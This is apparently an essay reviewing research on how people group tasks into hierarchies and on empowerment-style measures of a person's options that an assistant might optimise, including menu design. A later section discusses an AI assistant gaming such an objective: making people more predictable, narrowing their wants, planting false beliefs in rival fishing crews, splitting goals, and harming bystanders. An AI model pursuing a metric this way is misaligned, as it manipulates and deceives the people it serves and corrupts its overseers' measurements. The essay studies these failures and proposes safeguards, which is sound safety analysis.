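Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, propose that people learn the hierarchy that makes it easiest to solve the tasks they expect to face. In their theory, the best hierarchy minimizes the average number of attempts needed to find the right solution by trial and error. A bad hierarchy can make learning slower than having none. In a simulation of a learner crossing a set of rooms, ready-made routines for reaching the doorways sped up learning, but routines for reaching the corners slowed it down.

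To test the theory on people, the researchers taught 40 adults which locations in a small town were next to each other, without showing them a map. Each of the ten locations had three neighbors, but a single link joined the two halves of the town. The researchers then asked them where they would put a bus stop. They made the two locations at the link their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

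Another experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three posts and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy for it groups positions by which post the largest disk is on. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one that crosses between groups once and one that crosses twice. Of 35 people, 17 usually crossed once and seven usually crossed twice. This fits the theory, but people might also avoid moving the largest disk because moving it takes the most preparation.

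*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* argues that people infer groups from experience, as if the world contained hidden clusters. People expect places in the same cluster to have many connections with each other and few with other clusters. They also expect most tasks to start and end in the same cluster, and places within a cluster to offer similar rewards.

In one test, 87 people traveled around a ring of ten subway stations. Many of their practice trips ran from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, or from 10 to 7, which should lead them to group stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. They then had to go from 6 to 1, which is five stops in either direction. The route through 5 crosses one boundary between groups, and the route through 7 crosses two. Of the 87 people, 58 set off towards 5, as the theory predicts.

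Removing station 10 made the route through 7 one stop shorter, but 53 of 78 people with similar training still started on the longer route. When people could see the whole map, 44% of those with this training started on the longer route, compared with 24% of those who had practised only random trips. Rewards had a weaker effect. In an experiment where only the rewards suggested the groups, 102 of 174 people took the route that crossed fewer group boundaries.

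In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) suggest that people choose subgoals to reduce the computation that planning requires. If a route has six steps with three choices at each, searching the whole route could mean considering 3⁶, or 729, possibilities. Someone who first plans how to reach a café halfway along needs two searches of up to 27 possibilities each. The café is a good subgoal if the computation it saves outweighs any detour, even for someone who makes the trip only once.

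People may also simplify a problem by ignoring parts of it. In the theory of Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, the value of a simplified representation is

utility of the plan it leads to − number of details considered.

The plan's utility depends on how well it works in the real situation, so ignoring an important detail reduces that utility. Leaving out a detail is also a form of abstraction, because the person treats situations with and without that detail as the same.

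In the first experiment, 161 people navigated 12 mazes with seven obstacles each and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should consider. Another 78 people had to remember which of two obstacles had been in the maze. These mazes included obstacles that mattered for planning but were far from the best route, so passing close by couldn't be the only reason people remembered them.

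The researchers also tested people who saw the same patterns without planning, and others who followed a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route. After the researchers accounted for what both groups remembered, the theory still helped predict what the planners remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

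### Many tasks can't separate the theories

The first three theories predict that people will pick out a bottleneck, such as the link between the two halves of Solway's town. Correa and colleagues therefore compared the theories' predictions on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations and tested 806 people on 30 of them. After practising trips, people answered questions such as which location they would set as a subgoal on the way from A to B.

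This table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers to that question than random guessing did. Higher is better:

| What determines the subgoals | Score |
|---|---|
| how many of the shortest routes pass through a location | 5,598 |
| planning cost, if people search one step ahead, then two, and so on | 5,183 |
| planning cost, if people explore all nearby locations before farther ones | 4,413 |
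| the hierarchy that makes expected tasks easiest | 3,930 |
| inferred clusters | 3,679 |
| how often the person had visited a location | 3,223 |
| planning cost, if people search at random | 687 |

The theory based on how much computation planning takes ranks near the top or at the bottom, depending on how people search. Their search is mostly invisible, and Correa and colleagues couldn't determine which method people used. An assistant has the same difficulty, because inferring a person's subgoals from their choices would require guessing how they plan.

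The simple rule in the first row predicted best, and people may use something like it as a shortcut. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two theories that divide a map into regions, because Correa and colleagues had to convert those regions into subgoals, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Two groupings behind the same choices

Li and Collins (2025), in *An algorithmic account for how humans efficiently learn, transfer, and compose hierarchically*, studied how people learn rules that depend on two things at once. In their experiment, 1,026 students opened an outer treasure chest, which was gold or silver, and then an inner one, which was red or blue. The right key for the inner chest depended on both colors. One rule was as follows:

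| | Red inner chest | Blue inner chest |
|---|---|---|
| Gold outer chest | key 5 | key 6 |
| Silver outer chest | key 7 | key 8 |

Someone could store this rule in two ways. They could group by the outer chest, so that when they see gold, they get ready to use 5 for red and 6 for blue. Or they could group by the inner chest, so that when they see red, they think back to the outer chest and use 5 for gold and 7 for silver. Li and Collins call the first structure forward in time and the second backward. Both lead to the right key every time, so an observer can't tell which one a person uses, however long they watch.

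A new task can show which way a person groups the chests. Suppose the rule changes, and the person discovers that gold and red now need key 6. If they group by the inner chest, they already know a pattern with key 6 for gold, the one they used for blue. That pattern has key 8 for silver, so they should now try key 8 for silver and red. If they group by the outer chest, they have no reason to change what they do after a silver chest, so they should still try key 7.

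Someone who had memorized the four combinations separately would also try 7. To tell that person from one who groups by the outer chest, the observer needs a different change. If gold and red now need key 7, a person who groups by the outer chest should expect gold to follow the old silver pattern, and so should try 8 for gold and blue. The person who memorized the combinations separately should stay with 6.

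Li and Collins used tests of this kind with three new rules. For two of them, forward and backward models explained people's choices about equally well when people met the same rule twice. People could assemble the third rule from patterns they had already learned, but only if they had grouped by the inner chest. The backward model fitted better in every group that met this rule. It also explained why learning one of the other two rules seemed to help people with the other.

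The researchers had expected forward structures, as in most models of hierarchical learning. The two-level hierarchies described earlier don't show whether people use forward structures, since a person could choose the group from either chest. The order of the chests' colors was random, and Li and Collins suggest that tasks in which people plan ahead might favor forward structures instead. The main analysis also covered only the 591 best performers, all from one university.

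### Signs of a grouping

**Pauses at boundaries.** In another experiment on the subway ring, with 127 people, moves between clusters were slower than moves within them. The difference remained even when people had practised the moves within a cluster no more than the moves between clusters. Correa and colleagues also found that people slowed down at their subgoals, but had not designed their experiment to measure this. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (2016), Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues found distinct brain signals when people changed lines.

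People also pause when a step is unfamiliar or surprising, or when someone interrupts them. A pause before choosing an export format may only mean that the person is reading the list. An observer should compare steps that are equally difficult and equally well practised.

**Errors that stay within a group.** Someone who presses 7 when the right key is 5 has chosen a key that would be right for the same inner chest with a different outer one. Pressing 6 instead suggests that they ignored the inner chest. In the first block of the experiment, most wrong first presses were of these two kinds, especially the first kind. People seem to have started with a rule that was too simple and added the missing distinction later.

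Forgetting the color of the outer chest or accidentally pressing the wrong key would produce the same error. In the ellipse experiment, people often confused neighboring shapes, probably because they couldn't see them clearly. Li and Collins estimate that people took up to about 100 trials to learn the full rule, so mistakes from the first few trials are also weak evidence of how someone groups things afterwards.

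**Transfer to new tasks.** People who have grouped two things should apply what they learn about one to the other. In one experiment, 32 students saw a network of gold mines and learned that one mine had just produced twice the usual amount. When asked to choose between two other mines, 24 picked the one in the same cluster as the first.

People may also do well on a new task because of general practice or because the task is easy. Li and Collins found that people made fewer extra errors on the rule that preserved the inner-chest groups than on one of the others. The difference was modest, and it was significant in only one of two comparisons, each with a separate sample of people who had learned that other rule. The pattern of errors on a new task is therefore more informative than the score alone.

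**Naming.** People can also tell an observer about their groups. In the study by Correa and colleagues, asking for a subgoal and asking for a location "along the way" gave almost the same average answers (correlation 0.98). Asking where people would like to teleport gave rather different answers (correlation 0.58 with the answers to each of the other two questions).

People's stated subgoals were only a weak guide to their routes. When there were several equally short routes, the one a person had taken passed through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among those routes at random. The researchers asked about subgoals several minutes after the trips, which may have weakened the link. The question may also have led some people to invent a subgoal they hadn't used.

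Some researchers ask people to make their groupings explicit. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, had people write programs that produced sequences of actions, because it is hard to infer a hierarchy from the actions alone. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) used a game in which players guide a robot and can save sequences of moves as reusable procedures. An observer can see these procedures, but the game encourages short programs, so players may create groupings that they wouldn't use elsewhere.

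An assistant could collect the names that users give to tasks during ordinary use. In *Learning a Hierarchical Planner from Humans in Multiple Generations* (2023), users teach an agent by giving it a goal and a hint in everyday language, and the agent adds both to a library. A name such as "prepare the monthly report" suggests that the user thinks of several steps as one task. But people may borrow names from colleagues or software, and two people can use the same name for different sets of steps.

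### Working backwards from behaviour

An observer can combine these signs using Bayes' rule:

P(grouping | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | grouping) × P(grouping).

A grouping becomes more plausible if it makes the observed behaviour more likely than rival groupings do. The results from the subway with a visible map show how slowly an observer can learn this way. Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to have the trained groups or to have practised only random trips. The probability that the person has the trained groups rises from 50% to 64% if they set off on the longer route, and falls to 43% if they choose the shorter one.

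If each such choice were independent and everyone in a group had the same chance of taking the longer route, the observer would need about 32 choices, on average, to become 95% confident that a person had the trained groups. But people might change their groups before the observer had seen that many. In the experiment with 127 people, the researchers changed the practice trips partway through, and people's preferred direction reversed within the same session, which lasted about 47 minutes.

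When two groupings make the behaviour equally likely, as with the two ways of storing the chest rule, applying Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities, so the conclusion depends entirely on what the observer assumed beforehand. A common assumption is that people use the simplest grouping that works. *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) notes that people who watch somebody solve a problem also interpret the actions as the output of a likely program, and asks which programs they expect. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* reports that Ho and others found a program's length was enough to explain people's behaviour adequately. But the simplest grouping isn't always the one a particular person has.

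Most automatic methods infer what a person wants, not how they group things. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) tested a model that infers from an action on a set of blocks which of two arrangements the agent is aiming for. It can also infer the action from the result. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.88. This measures agreement with human observers about goals and actions, so it doesn't show how accurately the model could identify anyone's groupings.

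*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) describes systems that infer a person's goal from their behaviour in a household, using language models to help predict how someone with a given goal would act. The paper's own method assumes that the goal is known and estimates how individuals differ in their actions and effort. Inferring groupings as those systems infer goals would require a language model to predict how people with different groupings would behave. Even if a model gives a sensible account of somebody's subgoals, the person may use different ones, since several accounts may fit the same behaviour.

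*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to inferring a hierarchy. From a few demonstrations of a task, it infers a program that describes the subgoals, the order of the steps and any physical constraints, while allowing for limits on the demonstrator's planning. The program could help a robot repeat the task, but even if it reproduces the demonstrator's actions, it may divide them differently from the way the demonstrator does. In *Learning to Decompose*, neural networks that learned to find routes through a network of locations developed subgoal preferences like those of people. A preference for certain subgoals can therefore emerge from learning routes and may not reflect a separate stored hierarchy.

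Asking questions can be quicker than waiting for informative behaviour. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) deals with subgoals that a person expects an assistant to achieve but hasn't mentioned. Its method finds bottlenecks that the person may believe every successful plan must pass through, and chooses which to ask about. Five possible subgoals can be combined in 32 ways, but five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right combination if the person answers accurately.

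An assistant could use the same approach for groupings, asking only when the answer would change how it helps. For example, if someone always exports a drawing and then emails it, the assistant can't tell whether they think of the two steps as one task. It could ask what they would do if the email system were down. Someone who thinks of the task as "send the drawing" might look for another way to deliver it, while someone who sees two separate tasks might export it and stop. But one answer wouldn't be conclusive, because the person may not need to send the drawing that day.

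## Should options that fit a person's abstractions count as cheaper?

An assistant with some idea of a person's habits and groupings could use it to estimate their options. A command they use every day would count in full, while one they have never tried would count for less or not at all.

### Counting options on a budget

Suppose a person has a prior policy q and can spend K bits of information on a choice. G is their goal and A is the action they take. Averaged over goals, their information cost is

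I(G;A) + D(p(a)‖q).

The one-level model gave the same formula, with situations in place of goals. The first term is the information that the person's actions carry about their goals. The second, which we can call the misfit, is the gap between the actions their goals call for overall and the actions that habit supplies. The total can't exceed K, so

I(G;A) ≤ K − misfit.

The person therefore has at most 2^K effective options, and fewer if their habits don't match their goals. This count is built from standard identities but is not an established measure.

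Abstractions affect the count through the prior policy. If a cook habitually chooses short pasta half the time, split evenly between penne and fusilli, choosing short pasta takes 1 bit of information and choosing between the two shapes takes 1 more. For practised sequences, the prior can assign probabilities to whole chunks instead of single steps.

As an example, take a program with 16 commands that each produce a different result. A person's habits give four familiar commands 15/16 of the probability, split evenly, and the other twelve share the remaining 1/16. A familiar command then costs log₂(64/15), or about 2.1 bits, and an unfamiliar one costs log₂ 192, or about 7.6 bits. The misfit depends on which commands the person's goals call for:

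| Commands needed, equally often | Information about the goal | Misfit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four familiar ones | 2 bits | 0.1 bits | 2.1 bits |
| all sixteen | 4 bits | 2.2 bits | 6.2 bits |
| the twelve unfamiliar ones | 3.6 bits | 4 bits | 7.6 bits |

With 3 bits for each choice, the person can reliably select only the four familiar commands. If their habits favored all 16 commands equally, 3 bits would let them choose among eight pairs, which count as eight options if the difference within a pair doesn't matter. To choose among eight individual commands, they would need habits spread evenly over just those eight.

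Someone who uses 3 bits to select an unfamiliar command can still succeed about 53% of the time, compared with 88% for any command if their habits favored no command over another. The count of four options assumes that we require near certainty.

It also assumes a separate limit for each choice, as in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016). If the limit applied to the average over situations, as in Gottwald and Braun, the person could save capacity on familiar commands and use an unfamiliar one about once in every six choices. This would give them as much variety as 7.5 equally likely options, close to the eight they would have with no misfit. An average limit suits someone who can take extra time over an unusual job, while a separate limit suits someone who has to respond quickly every time.

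### How existing measures treat familiarity

Plain empowerment for this program is 4 bits, or 16 options, whatever the person's habits. With a separate limit for each choice, the budgeted count reaches 16 only if the person's limit is at least about 7.6 bits.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the information between actions and later states under the person's actual behaviour instead of the distribution of actions that would maximise it. If the person uses each command as often as they habitually do, their effective empowerment is 2.4 bits, or 5.4 equally likely options. But somebody pressing commands at random would score the full 4 bits, so this variant measures variety whether or not the person controls it.

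Another approach limits the number of action sequences an agent can remember. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2009), in *Impoverished Empowerment*, simulated an agent that made three moves on a grid with walls. Its 64 possible sequences led to only 16 places. When the agent could remember 16 sequences, it kept one for each place. When it could remember only 12, it dropped the four places it could reach in the most ways. In another test, it could keep only four of 4,096 six-move sequences, and it typically kept sequences that were the only way to reach their end points.

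This is nearly the opposite of discounting unfamiliar options, because the method first drops the places that many routes lead to, which are probably the ones a wandering person knows best. It worked well for Anthony and colleagues' purpose, which was to find distinctive sequences and extend them with little computation. By keeping 16 sequences after every five moves, the agent could build 15-move sequences while examining 33,792 possibilities instead of about a billion.

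*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a "feasible empowerment" that includes only the action sequences an agent's resources allow. This is the closest measure to a budgeted count, but it treats each sequence as either feasible or not, so it could not represent the command that a person hits 53% of the time.

The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose does allow for partial success. For each goal g that a person might have, it asks how likely they would be to attain it if they tried. The answer is their capability C, which depends on the current state s:

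- C(s,g) = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C(s,g) = 0 if events have ended without it.
- Otherwise, C(s,g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′,g) in the next state s′.

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer to attain count for less. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

ζ has to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. This rewards reliability. Two certain outcomes count as two options, but four outcomes that the person can each attain half the time count as 4 × (1/2)², or only one.

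The capability depends on a model of how the person behaves. For the first version of the measure, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) suggests that people sometimes act from habit and sometimes deliberate, with an inverse temperature β setting how well they choose when they deliberate. A person who acts from habit half the time, whatever their goal, and otherwise always chooses correctly would succeed with a familiar command 62% of the time and an unfamiliar one 50% of the time. Familiarity makes little difference because it doesn't affect deliberate choices.

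In the rate-distortion models, habits also make deliberate choices easier or harder. If we use the success rates from those models instead (100% and 53% with 3 bits per choice), the person has 7.3 options by Heitzig and Potham's measure, compared with 12.4 if their habits were even. The measure can therefore count unfamiliar options for less without a separate penalty, because unfamiliarity lowers the chance of success.

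| Measure | Options in the example |
|---|---|
| plain empowerment | 16 |
| effective empowerment | 5.4 |
| empowerment with room for eight sequences | 8 |
| budgeted count, 3 bits for each choice | 4 |
| budgeted count, 3 bits on average | 7.5 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, 3 bits for each choice | 7.3 |

The budgeted count measures information about a person's goal, which isn't the same as success. The measure from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoids this weakness. They describe a person with two possible goals who attains the one they want 90% of the time. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. If somebody swaps the results of the person's actions, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. A budgeted count should therefore include only outcomes that the person was aiming for.

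The choice of measure also matters outside such contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and compared empowerment with the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal. The same state scored highest on both measures in only 58% of the environments.

### The case for a discount

The best argument for counting options that fit a person's abstractions as easier is that it predicts what people can do now. In the experiments described earlier, people under time pressure fell back on the keys they used most, even when those keys were wrong. An estimate that treated all keys alike would not have predicted this.

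Suppose a redesign removes four of the program's sixteen commands. Plain empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3.6 whichever four are removed. But the person with 3 bits for each choice loses every command they could reliably select if the familiar four are removed, at least until their habits adjust, and loses none of them if four others are removed. An assistant that relies on plain empowerment could therefore badly disrupt someone's work while measuring only a small loss.

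Treating options that fit a person's abstractions as requiring less effort also makes it easier to see who needs help. Without this adjustment, a newcomer and an expert using the same program have the same empowerment, although the expert can do far more with the program.

### The case against

The same calculation would let an assistant remove all twelve unfamiliar commands without lowering the count, because the discount is based on the person's present habits. With 3 bits and enough practice, the person could have learned to choose from eight commands instead of four, so the removal halves the number of options they could have had.

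It may also lead an assistant that adds up everyone's options to favor spending its time on experts. A new command that fits a group an expert already uses may count as an option for that expert straight away, while a newcomer would need lessons first.

The way an assistant combines people's scores can counteract this. Heitzig and Potham's group measure gives more weight to people with less power. In its simplest form, it improves as the sum of 1/(number of options) across people falls. Raising a newcomer from four options to five lowers that sum by 0.05, while raising an expert from eight to nine lowers it by only 0.014. So the assistant should help the newcomer unless the expert's extra option is more than 3.6 times as easy to provide. Without the discount, both people would score 16 and the assistant would have no reason to favor either.

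A more basic objection is that narrow habits don't prove that a person has narrow needs. The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to judging people's welfare by their satisfaction. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that people who have long been deprived may adjust their desires to what seems feasible. Philosophers call these adjusted desires adaptive preferences. Someone who has never been able to travel may stop wanting to, and their contentment is then poor evidence that travel wouldn't benefit them.

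The misfit term can't distinguish a person who wants only four results from one who has given up on the other twelve. Both use the four familiar commands, so if an observer infers their goals from what they do, the misfit is close to zero for both. An assistant would conclude that their habits suit them perfectly, although the second person has adapted to a lack of options.

Sen's alternative was to look at what people are able to do and be, whether or not they currently want it. Heitzig and Potham's measure follows this capability approach by including a wide range of possible goals instead of a person's actual ones. This only partly protects goals that a person has given up. If the model of behaviour includes the person's present habits, the person still has a low chance of attaining an unfamiliar goal, and ζ reduces that goal's weight further. At 53% reliability, an unfamiliar goal counts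 only 28% as much as a familiar one.

Some people have narrow habits because they chose to specialize, and they may not want an assistant to keep widening their interests. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone chose to specialize or adapted to a lack of choice. Asking might help, but someone who has given up on an option may not mention it.

### Separate counts for now, after learning and with help

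One reply to these objections is that a single count is trying to do too many jobs. An assistant could keep three:

| Count | Options in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| now | 4 | present habits |
| after learning | 8 | practice spreads the person's habits evenly over eight commands |
| with help | 16 | the assistant can tell when no familiar command will do, and can narrow the other twelve to the right six |

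In all three cases, the person has 3 bits for each choice. Separating the counts answers the first objection, because removing the twelve unfamiliar commands then lowers two of the three. It also shows what kind of support would help. If the count after learning is much higher than the count now, lessons are worth considering. If only the count with help is higher, the person may lack the capacity to manage alone.

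The count after learning doesn't protect any particular option, though. An assistant could remove eight of the sixteen commands, including the one the person would need most, and still leave eight to learn. The count with help would reflect this loss, so the three counts work better together than any one does alone.

They can also conflict. Learning eight commands makes the original four harder to choose, because selecting each one now takes 3 bits instead of 2.1. On a day when the person is tired and has only 2.5 bits available, they could reliably select all four with their old habits but none of the eight with their new ones. The counts can't determine how much a wider choice on good days is worth compared with a dependable one on bad days, so someone has to decide.

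The problem with the count with help is different, because there the assistant makes most of the choice. An unfamiliar command needs 7.6 bits, and in the table the assistant supplies 5 of them by narrowing the possibilities to six, which leaves the person to supply only 2.6. If the assistant wrongly assumes that a familiar command will do, the person may never see the one they need.

The person also loses these options if the assistant stops working. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that it might fail, so that it has a reason not to let people depend on it too much. Suppose an assistant can either teach the person, who then has eight options with or without it, or provide help that gives them 16 options while it works but leaves them with two if it fails. The simplest form of Heitzig and Potham's objective favors the choice with the lower average of 1/(number of options),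 so the assistant should prefer dependence if its chance of failing is below one in seven.

A small chance of failure on each occasion would therefore not discourage dependence here, but a risk of permanent failure would add up over time. At 1% a day, the chance that the assistant has permanently failed passes one in seven after 16 days.

Even with these problems, three counts are more informative than one. The current count is the right one for predicting how a person will cope in the short term. But an assistant deciding whether to remove an option permanently should also consider the other two counts and plain empowerment, which falls whenever a distinct outcome disappears.

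### What would an assistant do to raise the count?

So far the count has described a person's options. If an assistant's objective is to raise the count, any flaw in it can affect how the person lives. The assistant could raise it by improving the person's skills, changing their surroundings or changing their behaviour to suit the measure.

Some of these incentives are good. In a simulation by Heitzig and Potham, a robot trained to increase a person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. It did this in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go.

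Their measure also rewards making results clear. Suppose a robot can do one of two jobs, and a person has two buttons for choosing between them. If the person doesn't know which button is which, they get the job they want half the time. With ζ = 2, this counts as 2 × (1/2)², or half an option. Doing one of the jobs without offering a choice counts as one option, and giving the buttons reliable labels counts as two for a person who always uses them correctly. The robot therefore has a reason to label the buttons and then do the job shown on whichever one the person presses.

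Catching mistakes also raises the score. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, acting on the command immediately gives them a capability of 0.89 for each of two goals. Asking the person to confirm once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

Simplifying a person's surroundings can be good or bad. Heitzig and Potham point out that β may depend on the situation, which gives an assistant a reason to steer people towards situations where their β is higher. Suppose a person has eight equally accessible outcomes and a β of 2 in a noisy office. They attain their goal 51% of the time, and the measure gives them 2.1 options. If the assistant reduces the noise and raises β to 3, they have 4.4 options. If it instead moves them to an easier job with only four outcomes and a β of 4, they have 3.6. An assistant that can't reduce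 the noise therefore has a reason to move them to the easier job, even though this removes half of their outcomes.

(An assistant that shows a limited menu makes a similar trade between range and reliability.)

The most worrying way to raise a count is to make the person more predictable. Whether this works depends on how the designers define the objective. Suppose they reward the assistant according to the limit 2^(K − misfit), computed from the person's actual goals with a K of 3 bits. A person who used all sixteen commands equally would have a misfit of 2.2 bits and a limit of only 1.7 options. If the assistant persuaded this person to want only what they already do, the misfit would fall to zero and the limit would rise to eight. The limit would still be eight if the person gave up every command except one habitual one.

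Rewarding the information in the person's successful choices would avoid this mistake, because someone who always does the same thing conveys no information. Including all possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham do, also removes the reward for narrowing what a person wants. The assistant would then do better by teaching the person to use more commands.

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* fills in predictable text because writing it gives the programmer little influence over what happens next. If unfamiliar options were discounted, this routine work would instead count among the programmer's most secure options. Both views can be right, because handing over routine work frees capacity for other choices. But a person who never does it may lose the habit.

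Heitzig and Potham warn that an assistant might also raise people's power by giving them false beliefs about how others will behave. For example, two fishing crews might each hold back only if they expect the other to do the same. Telling each crew that the other will hold back could save the fish and leave both with more options, even if the assistant knows that at least one of them would otherwise have overfished. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe others will do and what the assistant expects those others to do. This would discourage the lie, but only if the assistant can estimate people's beliefs accurately.

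The list of possible goals can also be manipulated. If "coffee in the blue cup" and "coffee in the white cup" are counted as separate goals, an assistant could raise the count by buying more cups. Familiar activities are especially easy to divide like this, because people have words for their variations. Heitzig and Potham propose taking the goals from the possible states of the world instead of from a separate list, but somebody still has to decide how finely to describe those states.

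Raising one person's option count can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions.

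Changing the assistant's objective changed how often the harm happened on the same grids, so the layout alone didn't determine it. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. But the simulated people followed fixed policies, so the results don't show how often real people would adapt or object.

Giving unfamiliar options less weight could make such harm easier or harder to detect. Suppose the assistant moves a box onto the only route the bystander knows and leaves several other routes open. Plain empowerment might hardly change, while a measure that favors the bystander's familiar routes would fall sharply. If the assistant used this weighting only for its own user, it would have a reason to clear that user's usual route but none to check whether it had blocked someone else's.

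Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend separating monitoring from reward, which would help with many of these problems. They show how to estimate a lower limit on how much information outcomes carry about users' goals, using records of how often users get what they want and how many goals an average session satisfies. For example, if each user has one of sixteen equally likely goals, users succeed half the time, and the average session satisfies one goal, intended or not, then outcomes carry at least 1.05 bits about users' goals. They advise using this figure only to monitor an assistant, because an assistant rewarded for raising it could corrupt the measurement.

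## How many choices should an assistant show, and does grouping them help?

An assistant that can do hundreds of things for someone has to leave some of them off the menu. The power measure that Heitzig and Potham propose is highest for a menu of limited length, because people with limited capacity make more mistakes when they have more items to choose from. Plain empowerment, by contrast, is always higher for a longer menu.

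### The best length for a flat menu

Suppose a menu has k items, each with a different result, and the person wants exactly one of those results. Getting it is worth 1 and getting any other is worth nothing. A person with inverse temperature β then picks the right item with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

They might want any of the k results, so the measure gives them k × C^ζ options, where ζ sets how much reliability matters. A longer menu raises k but lowers C. The logarithm of the count is ln k − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1), and it peaks where 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives the best length:

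k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 items:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Options by the power measure | Power | Plain empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 3.0 | 1.6 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 4.8 | 2.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 5.3 | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 4.6 | 2.2 bits | 5.3 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 2.8 | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |
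| 361 | 5% | 1.0 | 0.01 bits | 8.5 bits |

With ζ = 2, the person gets what they want only about half the time even at the best menu length, and few people would accept that. This rate hardly depends on β, because the success rate at the peak is roughly 1 − 1/ζ. With ζ = 3, the best menu has nine or ten items and the person succeeds about 70% of the time. A designer who wanted at least 90% reliability at β = 3 could show only three items.

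The choice of ζ therefore matters a great deal, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 mainly on grounds of symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k results at will has log₂ k bits of power. If the result is instead random, with all k equally likely whatever the person does, the measure gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. They suggest that these two extremes should be equally far from zero, which requires ζ = 2. This symmetry is tidy, but it isn't evidence about how much reliability people want from a menu.

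The best length also depends heavily on β, rising from about 6 items at β = 2 to 54 at β = 4. But the peak is broad, so a wrong estimate of β does limited harm. If β is really 3, the best length gives the person 5.3 options. An assistant that takes β to be 4 and shows 54 items gives them 4.1, and one that takes β to be 2 and shows 6 items gives them 3.8.

A deeper problem is that the formula holds β constant however long the menu is. At β = 3, the person processes 1.28 bits when choosing from 19 items but only 0.15 bits when choosing from 361. With β constant, each bit must add a fixed amount to the chance of success to be worth processing. On a long menu the first few bits add very little, so the modelled person more or less gives up. Someone who still processed 1.28 bits could ideally pick the right item out of 361 about 24% of the time, which the measure would count as 22 options. So a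 limit on bits doesn't by itself justify a short menu. The justification has to come from the effort of using the information, including reading the list.

### Two short menus or one long one?

An assistant could also sort the 361 items into 19 groups of 19. If the person has β = 3 when choosing the group and again when choosing the item, they get both right 28% of the time. By the power measure, they have 28 options, or 4.8 bits, compared with almost 0 bits for the flat list.

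This large apparent benefit from grouping depends on the person making two choices with the full β at each. If they have to divide a β of 3 evenly between the stages, the best arrangement is three or four groups of three or four items, which gives only about 1 bit. Dividing β unevenly can raise this to about 1.4 bits, still well below the 2.4 bits from a single menu of 19.

Dividing β is a crude way to represent a fixed budget, since β is not an amount of information. A fairer test gives the person the same number of bits for the flat choice as for the two stages. Two choices from 19 items at β = 3 together use about 2.56 bits. With 2.56 bits, an ideal flat choice among all 361 items would succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 28% for the two stages. If the person processes nothing after opening a wrong group, the two stages use 1.95 bits on average, and the ideal flat choice still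 does better, at 34%. The two-stage chooser does worse because they often find the right group and then pick the wrong item in it, which gets no reward.

As the chain rule implied, then, grouping doesn't reduce the information needed to pick out one exact item. It can still help a real person in other ways:

- **Extra time.** A second screen gives the person a second chance to think. If they have time for it, they can process another 1.28 bits.
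- **Cheaper steps.** With 19 headings and 19 items, they have to read at most 38 lines instead of 361. The headings may also be easier to tell apart than the items are.
- **Work by the assistant.** If the assistant already knows which group the person needs, it can open that group for them. It then supplies log₂ 19, or 4.2 bits, of the choice, and the person succeeds 53% of the time.

All of this assumes that the person knows which group their item is in. Someone who has to guess the group will find the item only about 3% of the time, compared with 5% for the flat list.

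People may also choose a group less carefully if they don't expect to find the right item once they open it. An earlier version of Heitzig and Potham's model includes this effect by valuing the right group only at the person's chance of succeeding afterwards, so a group of 19 is worth 0.53 instead of 1. If we ignore the small discount for delay, 19 groups of 19 then give about 2.2 bits, less than the single menu of 19. The best two-stage arrangement at β = 3 is ten groups of six, which gives about 3.5 bits. Groups should be small enough that opening the right one makes success likely.

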